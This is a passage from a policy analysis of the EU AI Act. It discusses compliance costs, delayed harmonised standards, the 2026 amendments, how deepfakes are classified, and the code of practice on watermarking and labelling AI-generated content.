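The Commission's figures in its 2021 proposal for the Act were much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. They were lower partly because the Commission counted human oversight separately, as a yearly cost of €5,000 to €8,000 for the organisations that use a system.

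The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, published a far higher estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and that a business with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 figure is close to Renda and colleagues' highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and running it for a year. Members of Renda's team replied that the think tank had misused their numbers, because the 17% applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies starting from nothing.

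Even the lower estimates support the argument about small firms. If the CV firm has an annual turnover of €4 million, a new quality management system would cost it 5% to 8% of that. For a company a hundred times larger, the same system would cost less than 0.1% of turnover, and that company probably has one already.

These estimates are weak evidence for a delay because they concern the 2021 draft and measure the cost of the duties, not the extra cost of meeting them before standards exist. The European Union justified the postponement partly by citing a risk of "a significant increase in implementation costs", but the amending regulation gives no figure.

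### How far the standards have got

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The request covers ten areas, which the Commission lists in its answers on standards. The table combines Portail Qualité's July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), with later news.

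| Subject | Standard | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July; cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German public consultation closed on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
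| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The first standard, EN 18286, covers only Article 17, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". It can help the CV firm decide who must approve a new version, but not how to test that version for bias. After the standard was adopted, the Commission still had to check it against the Act and cite it in the Official Journal. This took three months, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation to 14 October.

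The standards are late partly because the Commission requested them fourteen months before the Act's final text appeared, so the experts started with a draft that legislators were still changing. They also could not simply copy international standards. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, did not match the Act's. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that the drafting committee had declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, because of "the specificities of the European context". This decision probably made the standards fit the Act better, but it gave the committee more to write.

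By October 2025 the standards were so delayed that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the final formal vote if its public consultation went well. In that case, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for most of them.

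The faster procedure leaves outsiders less time to object to a process that was already hard to observe. In May 2025, someone asked the Commission which organisations the committee's experts worked for, and requested the minutes of Working Group 2, which is drafting the text on risk management. That person later complained to the European Ombudsman. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements. Without such information, the public cannot tell how far companies are writing the rules that will later protect them.

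The finished standards may also settle less than companies hope. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the risk management draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to DIN's description of the project. The CV firm would still have to set its limit of 3 percentage points itself.

For cybersecurity, companies can partly rely on the Cyber Resilience Act instead. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for that law appeared on 18 November. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code of practice.

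### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that standards or other support were ready. The Annex III duties would have started six months after that decision, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the Annex I duties twelve months after it, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

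Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the final dates the fixed start dates for the duties. This gave companies certainty, but the duties could no longer start sooner if the standards were ready early. The two institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. In Parliament's press release, Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented the deal as a way to make the rules "more workable in practice" and support start-ups.

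Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Companies planning their budgets that spring therefore had to prepare for duties that might start in August or more than a year later, and those that prepared on time gained least from the delay.

### What became lighter and what survived

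Apart from the later dates, the main relief is for smaller companies. The original Act let only businesses with fewer than ten employees simplify parts of their quality management. The amended Article 63 extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies. The CV firm could therefore benefit, but a start-up owned by a large group could not. The simplified form for technical documentation is also open to "small mid-caps", which are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission estimated in November 2025 that simpler documentation and similar relief would save at least €225 million a year.

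Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. Most breaches carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the lower figure now applies to these companies. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to breaches of the bans in Article 5, which the same regulation expanded.

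The narrower definition of "safety component" means fewer AI features in regulated products will be high-risk. AI in a product is also no longer high-risk by this route if the product needs an outside check only because of issues that do not affect health or safety, such as some radio interference.

Machinery received the largest exception. Makers of AI-controlled machines will follow the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the exception mostly shifts the duties to another law. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until the machinery law has its own, so they are still waiting for the same committee. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection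 and the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

The Commission also wanted to end registration for systems in a listed area that their providers consider exempt. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the public entry. For example, a company that decides its recruitment tool is only "preparatory" must still register it and name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the tool.

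The main requirements on risk management, data and human oversight stayed in place, and some deployers must still assess effects on fundamental rights. Legislators also gave makers of older generative systems extra time to mark their output, but only until December 2026, not February 2027 as the Commission had proposed.

### The case against the delay

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, and eight partners including Amnesty International urged Parliament to reject the law. Their joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), argues that the delay rewards companies for launching early because systems already on the market are exempt. A competitor that launches a month after the deadline has to comply at once, so a company with a doubtful product has a reason to launch before then.

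EDRi also considers company size a poor measure of risk. A business with 600 employees can sell surveillance software to police forces across Europe, and its modest turnover does not lessen the harm to people the software wrongly identifies. EDRi accepts that small providers may need practical help to comply, but does not want that help to reduce protection.

Its alternative to the delay was timely guidance, well-funded authorities and usable compliance tools. EDRi accuses the Commission of relying heavily on talks with industry and providing no robust impact assessment. It also blames the machinery exception on pressure from industry and the German government, and warns that machinery law was not designed to address bias or worker monitoring. A standalone tool that scores workers' performance remains on the Annex III list, but the status of one built into a machine is less clear.

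EDRi is only partly right about company size. The amended Article 17 still requires the same level of protection from every provider, and a shorter form does not allow a company to skip a test. The lower fines are harder to defend, because a smaller penalty does not help a company understand its duties.

### Did late standards justify sixteen months?

There were good reasons for some delay, even though following a standard is voluntary and companies had known the Act's text since July 2024. The CV firm did not need a standard to discover that its assistant rejected too many qualified women. But without standards, two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same product, and neither would know which one an authority would accept. Providers of biometric systems would have been worse off, because they would all have needed one of the few notified bodies. National authorities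 were also late.

The first standard's progress gives a rough idea of how long the delay needed to be. EN 18286 took about eleven months from the start of its public consultation in autumn 2025 to its citation. CEN sent the risk management draft to its members for consultation in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the German consultation opened in September. At the same pace, the Commission would cite that standard between April and August 2027, leaving companies four to seven months before the duties begin in December. That is not much time for a firm that has to repeat its tests and perhaps redesign its product. The sixteen-month delay could prove too short if the other standards take longer.

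Guidance alone would probably not have solved the problem. The Commission missed its own deadline for the classification guidelines, and guidelines, unlike common specifications, do not give a presumption of conformity. The Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications when the standards bodies miss a deadline, so it could have started work on them in 2025. Writing them would have required much of the same scarce expertise, but even a short specification on testing for bias would have helped companies like the CV firm.

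Legislators could also have started the duties in stages. Companies can keep logs and write honest instructions for use without an agreed method of measuring fairness, and the standard for quality management is already available. Starting these duties in early 2027 would have given authorities something to inspect while the harder standards were being written.

The late standards do not justify permanently exempting systems that private companies launch before December 2027. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off improvements that might end it, such as a better underlying model. Applying the August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems to private employers' systems as well would have given companies time to adapt and removed most of the advantage of launching early.

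## Is making deepfakes a prohibited, high-risk or transparency matter?

Making a deepfake is usually a transparency matter under the AI Act. The provider of the tool must mark its output, and a professional who uses the tool must disclose that the result is artificial. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Deepfake generation is not on the high-risk list, but a deepfake tool can be high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as influencing an election.

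The category determines when the rules apply and the maximum fine for breaking them. The bans and transparency duties already apply, but the high-risk duties have not yet begun. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million (3% of turnover) for breaking a transparency duty and up to €70 million (7%) for breaking a ban.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, sound recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The definition does not cover text. The July 2026 amendments did not change it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published the same month, interpret each part of the definition.

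According to recital 134, the resemblance must be "appreciable". The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing the content with its subject, feature by feature. The two need not be identical. A cloned voice with the right accent and rhythm would presumably qualify even if a sound engineer could tell it from the original.

The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a photorealistic portrait of a woman who never existed can be a deepfake. It reads the word this broadly because images of invented people can also deceive, for example by presenting them as witnesses to a real bombing. But this reading leaves "existing" with very little meaning, and the Court of Justice might reject it. Only subjects that could not exist, such as dragons or elephants driving cars, are clearly excluded.

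Content can falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. A cloned voice reading a speech that a minister really published can still be a deepfake, because the recording is not authentic even though the words are accurate. The deployer's intentions don't affect whether content is a deepfake. *Always read the label*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that technology companies had hoped for a narrower definition, closer to the everyday sense of malicious impersonation.

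Whether content counts as a deepfake also depends on its context and audience. Filmgoers do not expect the scenery behind an actor to be real, so an AI-made backdrop in a film is unlikely to count. Content may count if it would fool part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or older people, even if most viewers would not be fooled. Deployers do not have to consider everyone who might see the content after strangers copy it elsewhere.

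Ordinary editing does not create a deepfake if it barely affects what people believe about the content. The Commission's examples include colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic touch-ups and removing a passer-by from the background. An edit's effect can depend on the context. Removing a passer-by from a hotel advertisement changes little, but removing one from a news photograph of a protest could mislead readers about who was there.

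The table applies these tests to some of the Commission's examples.

| Content | Deepfake? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | Yes | Listeners would think the presenters had spoken |
| Realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | It appears authentic, however harmless the message |
| Product picture that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | It misleads buyers about a real object |
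| Digitally rejuvenated actor in a film | Yes | The change affects how viewers see the performance |
| Real car against an AI-made background in an advertisement | No | The car itself is shown accurately |
| Sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | The scene is impossible |
| Cartoon version of a historical picture | No | Nobody would take it for a genuine record |

### The case for disclosure

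In 2024, legislators chose to require disclosure of deepfakes, as the Commission had proposed in 2021. The proposal classed police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk, but not software for making them. Parliament and the Council later removed the detection software from the high-risk list.

Supporters of disclosure argue that a deepfake typically does harm by making people believe something false, and that a label corrects the belief without banning the content. A disclosure rule still lets people use the same techniques to dub films, restore the voices of people who can no longer speak and mock politicians. Officials and software companies also don't have to decide which political videos are acceptable, because the rule concerns how a video is made, not whether its message is fair.

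But disclosure relies on the honesty of whoever publishes the content, and a fraudster will not label a cloned voice. The Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional use from the labelling duty. The European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity. Its May 2026 draft reportedly did not exempt deepfakes that anyone could see. The final version follows the Act's definition of a deployer more closely, but it leaves many of the deepfakes people encounter without a labelling duty.

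### The case for listing deepfakes as high-risk

Some researchers wanted the makers of deepfake tools to do more. *Tackling Deepfakes in European Policy* (2021), a study for the European Parliament by Mariëtte van Huijstee and colleagues, includes adding deepfake applications to the high-risk list among its policy options.

Classifying deepfake tools as high-risk is easiest to defend when the tools are specialised. Suppose a company sells a service that can clone a voice from thirty seconds of speech. Article 50 requires it to mark the recordings, but not to check whose voice a customer has uploaded. If the service were high-risk, Article 9 would require the company to identify foreseeable misuse, and fraud is an obvious example. The company might then check that the uploaded voice is the customer's own by asking them to read out a random sentence, whereas a person whose voice has been copied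 by a criminal has no comparable safeguard.

Classifying deepfake tools as high-risk would be difficult because Article 3(60) defines deepfakes broadly. The definition covers a flattering AI-generated picture of a shoe as well as a forged confession. A high-risk category based on it would therefore include nearly every realistic image generator, and makers of ordinary advertising software would have to meet the full high-risk requirements. Legislators could accept this definition in 2024 because the duty attached to it was light.

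High-risk status would also help less than it seems to, because providers would probably assess their own tools, as they do for most listed high-risk uses.

Adding voice cloning in general to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III would require new legislation. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, and under Article 7 it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas. It could perhaps add a type of deepfake tool used in elections, because democratic processes are one of those areas.

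### The case for a ban

Labelling non-consensual intimate deepfakes as fake cannot prevent the harm they do, because that harm does not depend on deception. If a woman's colleagues pass around a fake nude picture of her, it humiliates her even if they all know it is fake. The European Union gives this kind of reason for the 2026 ban in the recitals of the amending regulation, which describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse.

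The ban therefore does not use the definition of a deepfake. It requires a realistic depiction of the person but not of the scene. The ban would cover a lifelike nude of a real woman standing on Mars, even though nobody would believe she had been there, but it would not cover a crude cartoon.

Extending the ban to all deepfakes of people who have not consented would be much harder to justify. Consent distinguishes abusive sexual images from legitimate ones fairly well, but requiring it for political or artistic deepfakes would let powerful people block criticism, since politicians rarely consent to satire. Historians also cannot get consent from people who have died. The European Union defends the current ban as a proportionate limit on free expression partly on the grounds that it is narrow.

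Disclosure suits misleading content if the publisher is willing to label it. A ban is appropriate for content that is abusive whether or not anyone believes it. The case for high-risk duties is strongest when the user intends to deceive people and the toolmaker could have made that harder.

### How a deepfake tool can attract stricter rules

A provider that complies with Article 50 can still break other parts of the Act. Recital 137 says that meeting the transparency duties does not make a system or its output lawful, so the stricter rules apply in addition to marking and labelling.

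Point 8(b) of Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider must intend the system to have this effect, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The system does not have to actually change any votes. A talking avatar of a candidate, designed to win over voters one by one, would meet both conditions.

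Under the Commission's draft, a tool that only generates campaign material would not be high-risk. The Commission says that software for drafting slogans and messages, which a party then reviews and delivers, only assists in preparing a campaign. This makes sense for a slogan that a human editor rewrites, but less so for a finished video, because voters see exactly what the system produced. The exclusion in point 8(b) gives the example of tools that organise campaigns administratively or logistically, and a video generator hardly fits that description. The Commission could fix this in the final version by separating drafting aids from tools that produce the content voters see.

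In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, welcomes the draft as broader than expected. Its main concern is general chatbots. The draft implies that a chatbot with no safeguards against influencing elections could be high-risk, and the network wants the Commission to state this clearly and explain which safeguards are enough. The network mentions the exclusion for campaign material but does not ask the Commission to change it. It expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

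**Harmful deception.** Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate someone's friend or relative in a scam.

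In that example, the system itself talks to the victim. The ban is harder to apply to the maker of an ordinary voice-cloning tool whose customer plays a recording over the phone, because it is the customer who deceives the victim. For sexual material, legislators expressly banned systems that lack adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Article 5(1)(a) has no similar wording, so it is difficult to argue that a voice tool breaks that ban merely because its safeguards are poor.

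**Sexual material.** The 2026 bans can apply to a large chatbot without adequate safeguards as well as to a small "nudification" app.

If a deepfake tool runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must reduce large-scale risks, but this duty does not change the tool's category. The European Commission says that marking output at the model level can be one of the measures the provider takes.

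### Four cases

| Case | What the tool's provider owes | What the user owes | What the Act regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comedy programme's satirical video of a politician | Marking | A discreet disclosure | The output |
| A cloned voice used for fraud | Marking | Disclosure; the use may also break the ban on harmful deception | The output and possibly the use |
| A synthetic video built to shift votes | Marking; high-risk duties from December 2027 if the tool is intended to sway voters | A clear label | The output, and the tool if it has an electoral purpose |
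| A nude image of a real person without consent | Not to supply a tool intended for this, or one without adequate safeguards | Not to use any AI system for this purpose, if acting professionally | The tool and its professional use |

The comedy programme can disclose its use of AI in a way that does not spoil viewers' enjoyment if the video is evidently satirical. If the video is also presented as news, the European Commission expects the ordinary label. If the video is too absurd for anyone to believe, it is not a deepfake and the programme would not have to label it. A private individual who posts a satirical video for fun does not have to label it either, but the maker of the AI tool must still mark the video.

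The duty to disclose is poorly suited to the fraud case, because the fraud depends on the victim believing the voice is real. A criminal who regularly makes money this way would count as a professional user under the Commission's guidance and so could also be fined under the AI Act, though a fine adds little to a prison sentence. The company behind the voice tool has generally met its duties under the Act if it has marked the recording as artificial.

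Suppose an agency uses a general video generator to make an election video that shows a candidate withdrawing from the race. The generator is not high-risk, because its provider did not intend it for elections. The agency must label the video, even if it is outside the EU, as long as it foresees that people in the EU will see the result. But a party that commissions the video and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer and has no duties under Article 50. The ban on harmful deception may not apply. The deceived voters might well have decided differently, but it is uncertain whether a vote cast on false information counts as "significant harm" to a person or group.

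The nude image is the only case in which the Act directly requires the provider to prevent the output, whether or not it is labelled. But the ban on use applies only to deployers, so a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home is a matter for criminal law. *Directive (EU) 2024/1385* requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publish fake material that shows someone in sexually explicit activities without consent, if it is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to write this into national law, and the directive does not require them to punish someone who never shares the image publicly.

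### Is there a gap for fraud and defamation?

Critics of the Act argue that it leaves people exposed to deepfakes that are harmful but not sexual. Most of these are already illegal under other laws. Fraud is a crime in every member state, including when it is committed with a cloned voice. National defamation law covers a fake video that shows a teacher making racist remarks, although victims can win a case much more easily in some countries than in others. Some governments have gone further. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to harm someone by distributing, without their consent, images, videos or voices that were made or altered with AI and could pass for genuine.

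Data protection law covers some of the people whom the AI Act exempts. A deepfake of an identifiable living person contains personal data, so its maker needs a legal basis. EU data protection law does not protect the dead. Like the AI Act, it exempts private household activities, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data on a website open to everyone is not a household activity. Someone who publicly posts a deepfake of a neighbour may therefore break data protection law even though the AI Act does not require a label.

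The Digital Services Act governs the distribution of deepfakes. It requires hosting services to process reports of illegal content, and a label saying "made with AI" does not make a defamatory video lawful. It also requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and suggests prominently marking deceptive content as one way to do so. According to the European Commission, this measure covers fakes made with any technology. It can also cover fakes made by private users, which partly compensates for their exemption in the AI Act.

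These laws mostly help after the harm has begun, and they work badly for fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. A similar call in the EU would also be illegal, but the criminals might be on another continent, and there would be no public post for a platform to remove. Victims of defamation are somewhat better placed because they can report a public video, though thousands of people may see it first.

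The AI Act therefore leaves a gap, though a narrower one than critics suggest. It does not generally require the maker of a voice-cloning or face-swapping tool to take reasonable steps against foreseeable fraud or defamation, although the maker is often the only party able to act before anyone is harmed. A duty limited to tools that copy a particular person's face or voice would fit the problem better than listing every deepfake tool as high-risk. Providers could meet it by checking consent, limiting anonymous use and responding to reports of abuse, with exceptions for satire and other lawful uses of a public figure's likeness. Criminals could still download a free model and run it themselves, so the duty would mainly stop those who rely on commercial services.

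## Can marks and labels on synthetic content do their job?

Marks and labels can do part of their job. A machine-readable mark can show that a picture or recording came from a particular company's tool. This matters because marking is often the only duty the AI Act places on the maker of a voice-cloning or image tool. But a missing mark does not show that a picture is real, because many tools add no mark and marks can disappear when people edit or share a file. Visible labels make people somewhat less likely to believe false content, but the content often keeps much of its influence.

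### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can read the mark and people have a way to detect it. The European Commission considers a mark without a detector insufficient. The duty covers images, audio, video and text, including content nobody could mistake for the real thing, such as a picture of a dragon.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake. They must also say when AI wrote or altered a text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as a report on a council's budget posted on a website.

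Under Article 50(5), people must be told that content is synthetic no later than their first exposure to it. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detector, so people who never think to check learn nothing from the mark.

Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that leave the original material and its meaning substantially the same. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

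| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text or rewriting it in another style |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Transcribing a conversation | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

Treating translation as a minor alteration is lenient, since a poor translation can change the meaning more than a careful summary does. The Commission also excludes computer code, very short outputs such as captions, and messages that only machines read.

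Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only discreet disclosure. The disclosure can appear in a film's credits or a gallery's exhibition leaflet. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission interprets these categories strictly.

A publisher does not have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood reports that a cursory check is not enough. But publishers do not have to keep a record of each review, so an authority would struggle to prove that nobody had read a particular article. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper must label a deepfake even if an editor has checked it carefully.

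Both duties also have an exception for AI that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

### How a mark gets into a file

The simplest mark is metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. A provider can add a digital signature, which lets software detect changes to the signed information, but the signature cannot stop someone from deleting the metadata altogether. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

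A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice. In a simple version for images, software uses a secret key to assign each pixel a plus or a minus in a random-looking sequence. It makes the plus pixels one step brighter and the minus pixels one step darker, on a scale of 0 to 255. To check a picture, the detector adds up the brightness of the plus pixels, subtracts that of the minus pixels and divides the result by the number of pixels.

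Suppose a picture has one million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps around the average. Without a watermark, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out, and the score typically falls within 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05 of zero. With the watermark, the score is about 1, twenty times that variation. If someone crops the picture to a hundredth of its area, the typical variation rises to 0.5, and a score of 1 is no longer convincing evidence of a watermark. The detector must also work out which part of the pattern the remaining piece contains. Modern systems often use neural networks to design the pattern, and some add it to the random noise from which an image model builds its picture.

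Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust, but a language model usually has several suitable choices for its next token. At each step, the watermarking software can use a secret key to put half of the possible tokens on a preferred list and nudge the model towards them. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text will be preferred by chance. If the nudge raises this to 60%, a watermarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 120 preferred tokens instead of 100.

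Ordinary text reaches 120 about 0.3% of the time, but a detector with that cut-off would miss roughly half of watermarked texts. Watermarked texts of 1,000 tokens average 600, which ordinary text of that length reaches less than once in a billion times. A watermark can therefore work well for a long report but poorly for a short social media post.

### What the code of practice requires from providers

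The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, turns the two duties into specific measures. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models, and companies can sign the section for providers, the one for deployers, or both.

Bontcheva and colleagues found that no single technique was good enough for most content that can spread online, so signatories generally have to use two.

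| Technique | Status in the code | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required if the file format can carry it | Software reads a signed note in the file | Other software can strip the note |
| Watermark | Required, except in text under 200 tokens | Software finds a hidden pattern | Heavy editing weakens it |
| Fingerprinting | Optional | Software compares a condensed description of the content with a database | The provider must maintain the database |
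| Logging | Optional | Software searches a record of everything the system has generated | The record may contain private material |
| Forensic detection | Optional | Software looks for traces typical of AI | It is not yet reliable enough |

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Some closed products, such as a car's navigation system, also need only one technique if their output cannot leave the device. A provider may replace the two required techniques with another method if it can prove to the authorities that the method works at least as well.

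The code does not name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, believes only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where a file came from and how people have changed it.

Fingerprinting still works after some changes to the content, whereas logging keeps an exact copy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the code requires both methods to be secure and preserve privacy but doesn't explain in detail how. A provider that uses either must let users control how long it keeps their data.

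Signatories must offer a free detector for each technique they use. It can be a downloadable program, an online service or a public specification that others can use to build one. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and authorities never have to pay.

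If a detector requires people to upload content, the provider must delete that content immediately after the check. Providers may restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used a chatbot might therefore be unable to check. This is probably wise, because such a detector could often be wrong about a short essay.

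Article 50(2) requires marks and detectors to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Under the code, they are effective if people can find and understand the results, and reliable if the detector makes few errors on unaltered content. They are robust if the marks survive ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and the provider has tested them against deliberate attacks.

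The code sets no maximum error rate. Providers test their own marks against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and authorities can review the results. The CV firm similarly chose the limit its product had to meet. The code does not expressly require providers to publish their error rates, so a fact-checker may not know how far to trust a particular detector.

Interoperability means people can check content without knowing which company's tool made it. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a common way to send requests to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector, a shared detector, or something comparable. A shared watermark would also help. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies working with Google on transparency across platforms.

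### The EU icon

Deployers who sign the code must use the free EU icon or an equivalent one for visible labels. The EU icon's main element is the letters "AI". One version adds "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for other information.

People must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. On a picture, it could go in the top right corner. On a video, it must appear at the start and after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. An audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken notice. For text, the label can go near the headline.

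The Commission tested several icon designs with users in some member states. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified", but they give no figures. People can also notice an icon without changing their minds because of it.

### Legal effect and signatories

The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board followed a day later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories can therefore use the code to demonstrate compliance across the EU, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that have not signed must demonstrate compliance by other means. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects them to face closer scrutiny.

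The Commission's final guidelines, which are not binding, followed on 20 July. They explain which content and companies the duties cover, while the code deals with how to comply.

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include the airline Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several news sites.

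Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose models, signed this one. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents the decision as a continuation of the company's work on labelling since February 2024. Companies find it easier to accept rules that resemble what they already do. The image companies Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list of signatories, and neither is xAI. They still have to mark their output, and this requirement now covers their older systems too.

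### How many tools add marks?

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied. They drew the sample mainly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and from popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They generated at least two images with each system, including one from a prompt that openly asked for a deepfake. They searched the image files for metadata and watermarks and read the providers' documentation.

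They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Marks were much more common in systems from companies that had built their own model (8 of 10) than in the rest (11 of 40). Twelve systems used metadata and eight used watermarks. Only Google's Gemini used both, which is roughly what the code now requires.

Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always added one to the deepfake image. Another five did so only in the free version or if the user chose to have one, for a total of nine (18%).

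The 38% may be slightly too low, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect a secret watermark unless the company had mentioned it or published a detector. Adoption has probably risen since then, given the legal duty and the number of signatories. The difference between model developers and other companies is the more lasting concern. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs watermarked some of their models' output, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in the output of many apps built on those models.

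The code encourages model developers to build watermarking into their models but does not require it. An app maker can rely on its supplier's mark but is still responsible if the mark is missing. Small app makers therefore need to check whether the models they are buying mark their output.

### Do marks survive?

Good watermarks survive much ordinary handling. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal and colleagues (2025) found that a version of Google's watermark resisted common changes to images better than the other methods they compared it with. The researchers work for Google, which had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames.

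Independent results for sound are less encouraging. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine methods against 22 kinds of distortion, including deliberate attacks, and no method withstood all of them. A watermark can still be useful if it survives the most common changes in practice, but a single overall success rate may not show which changes defeat it.

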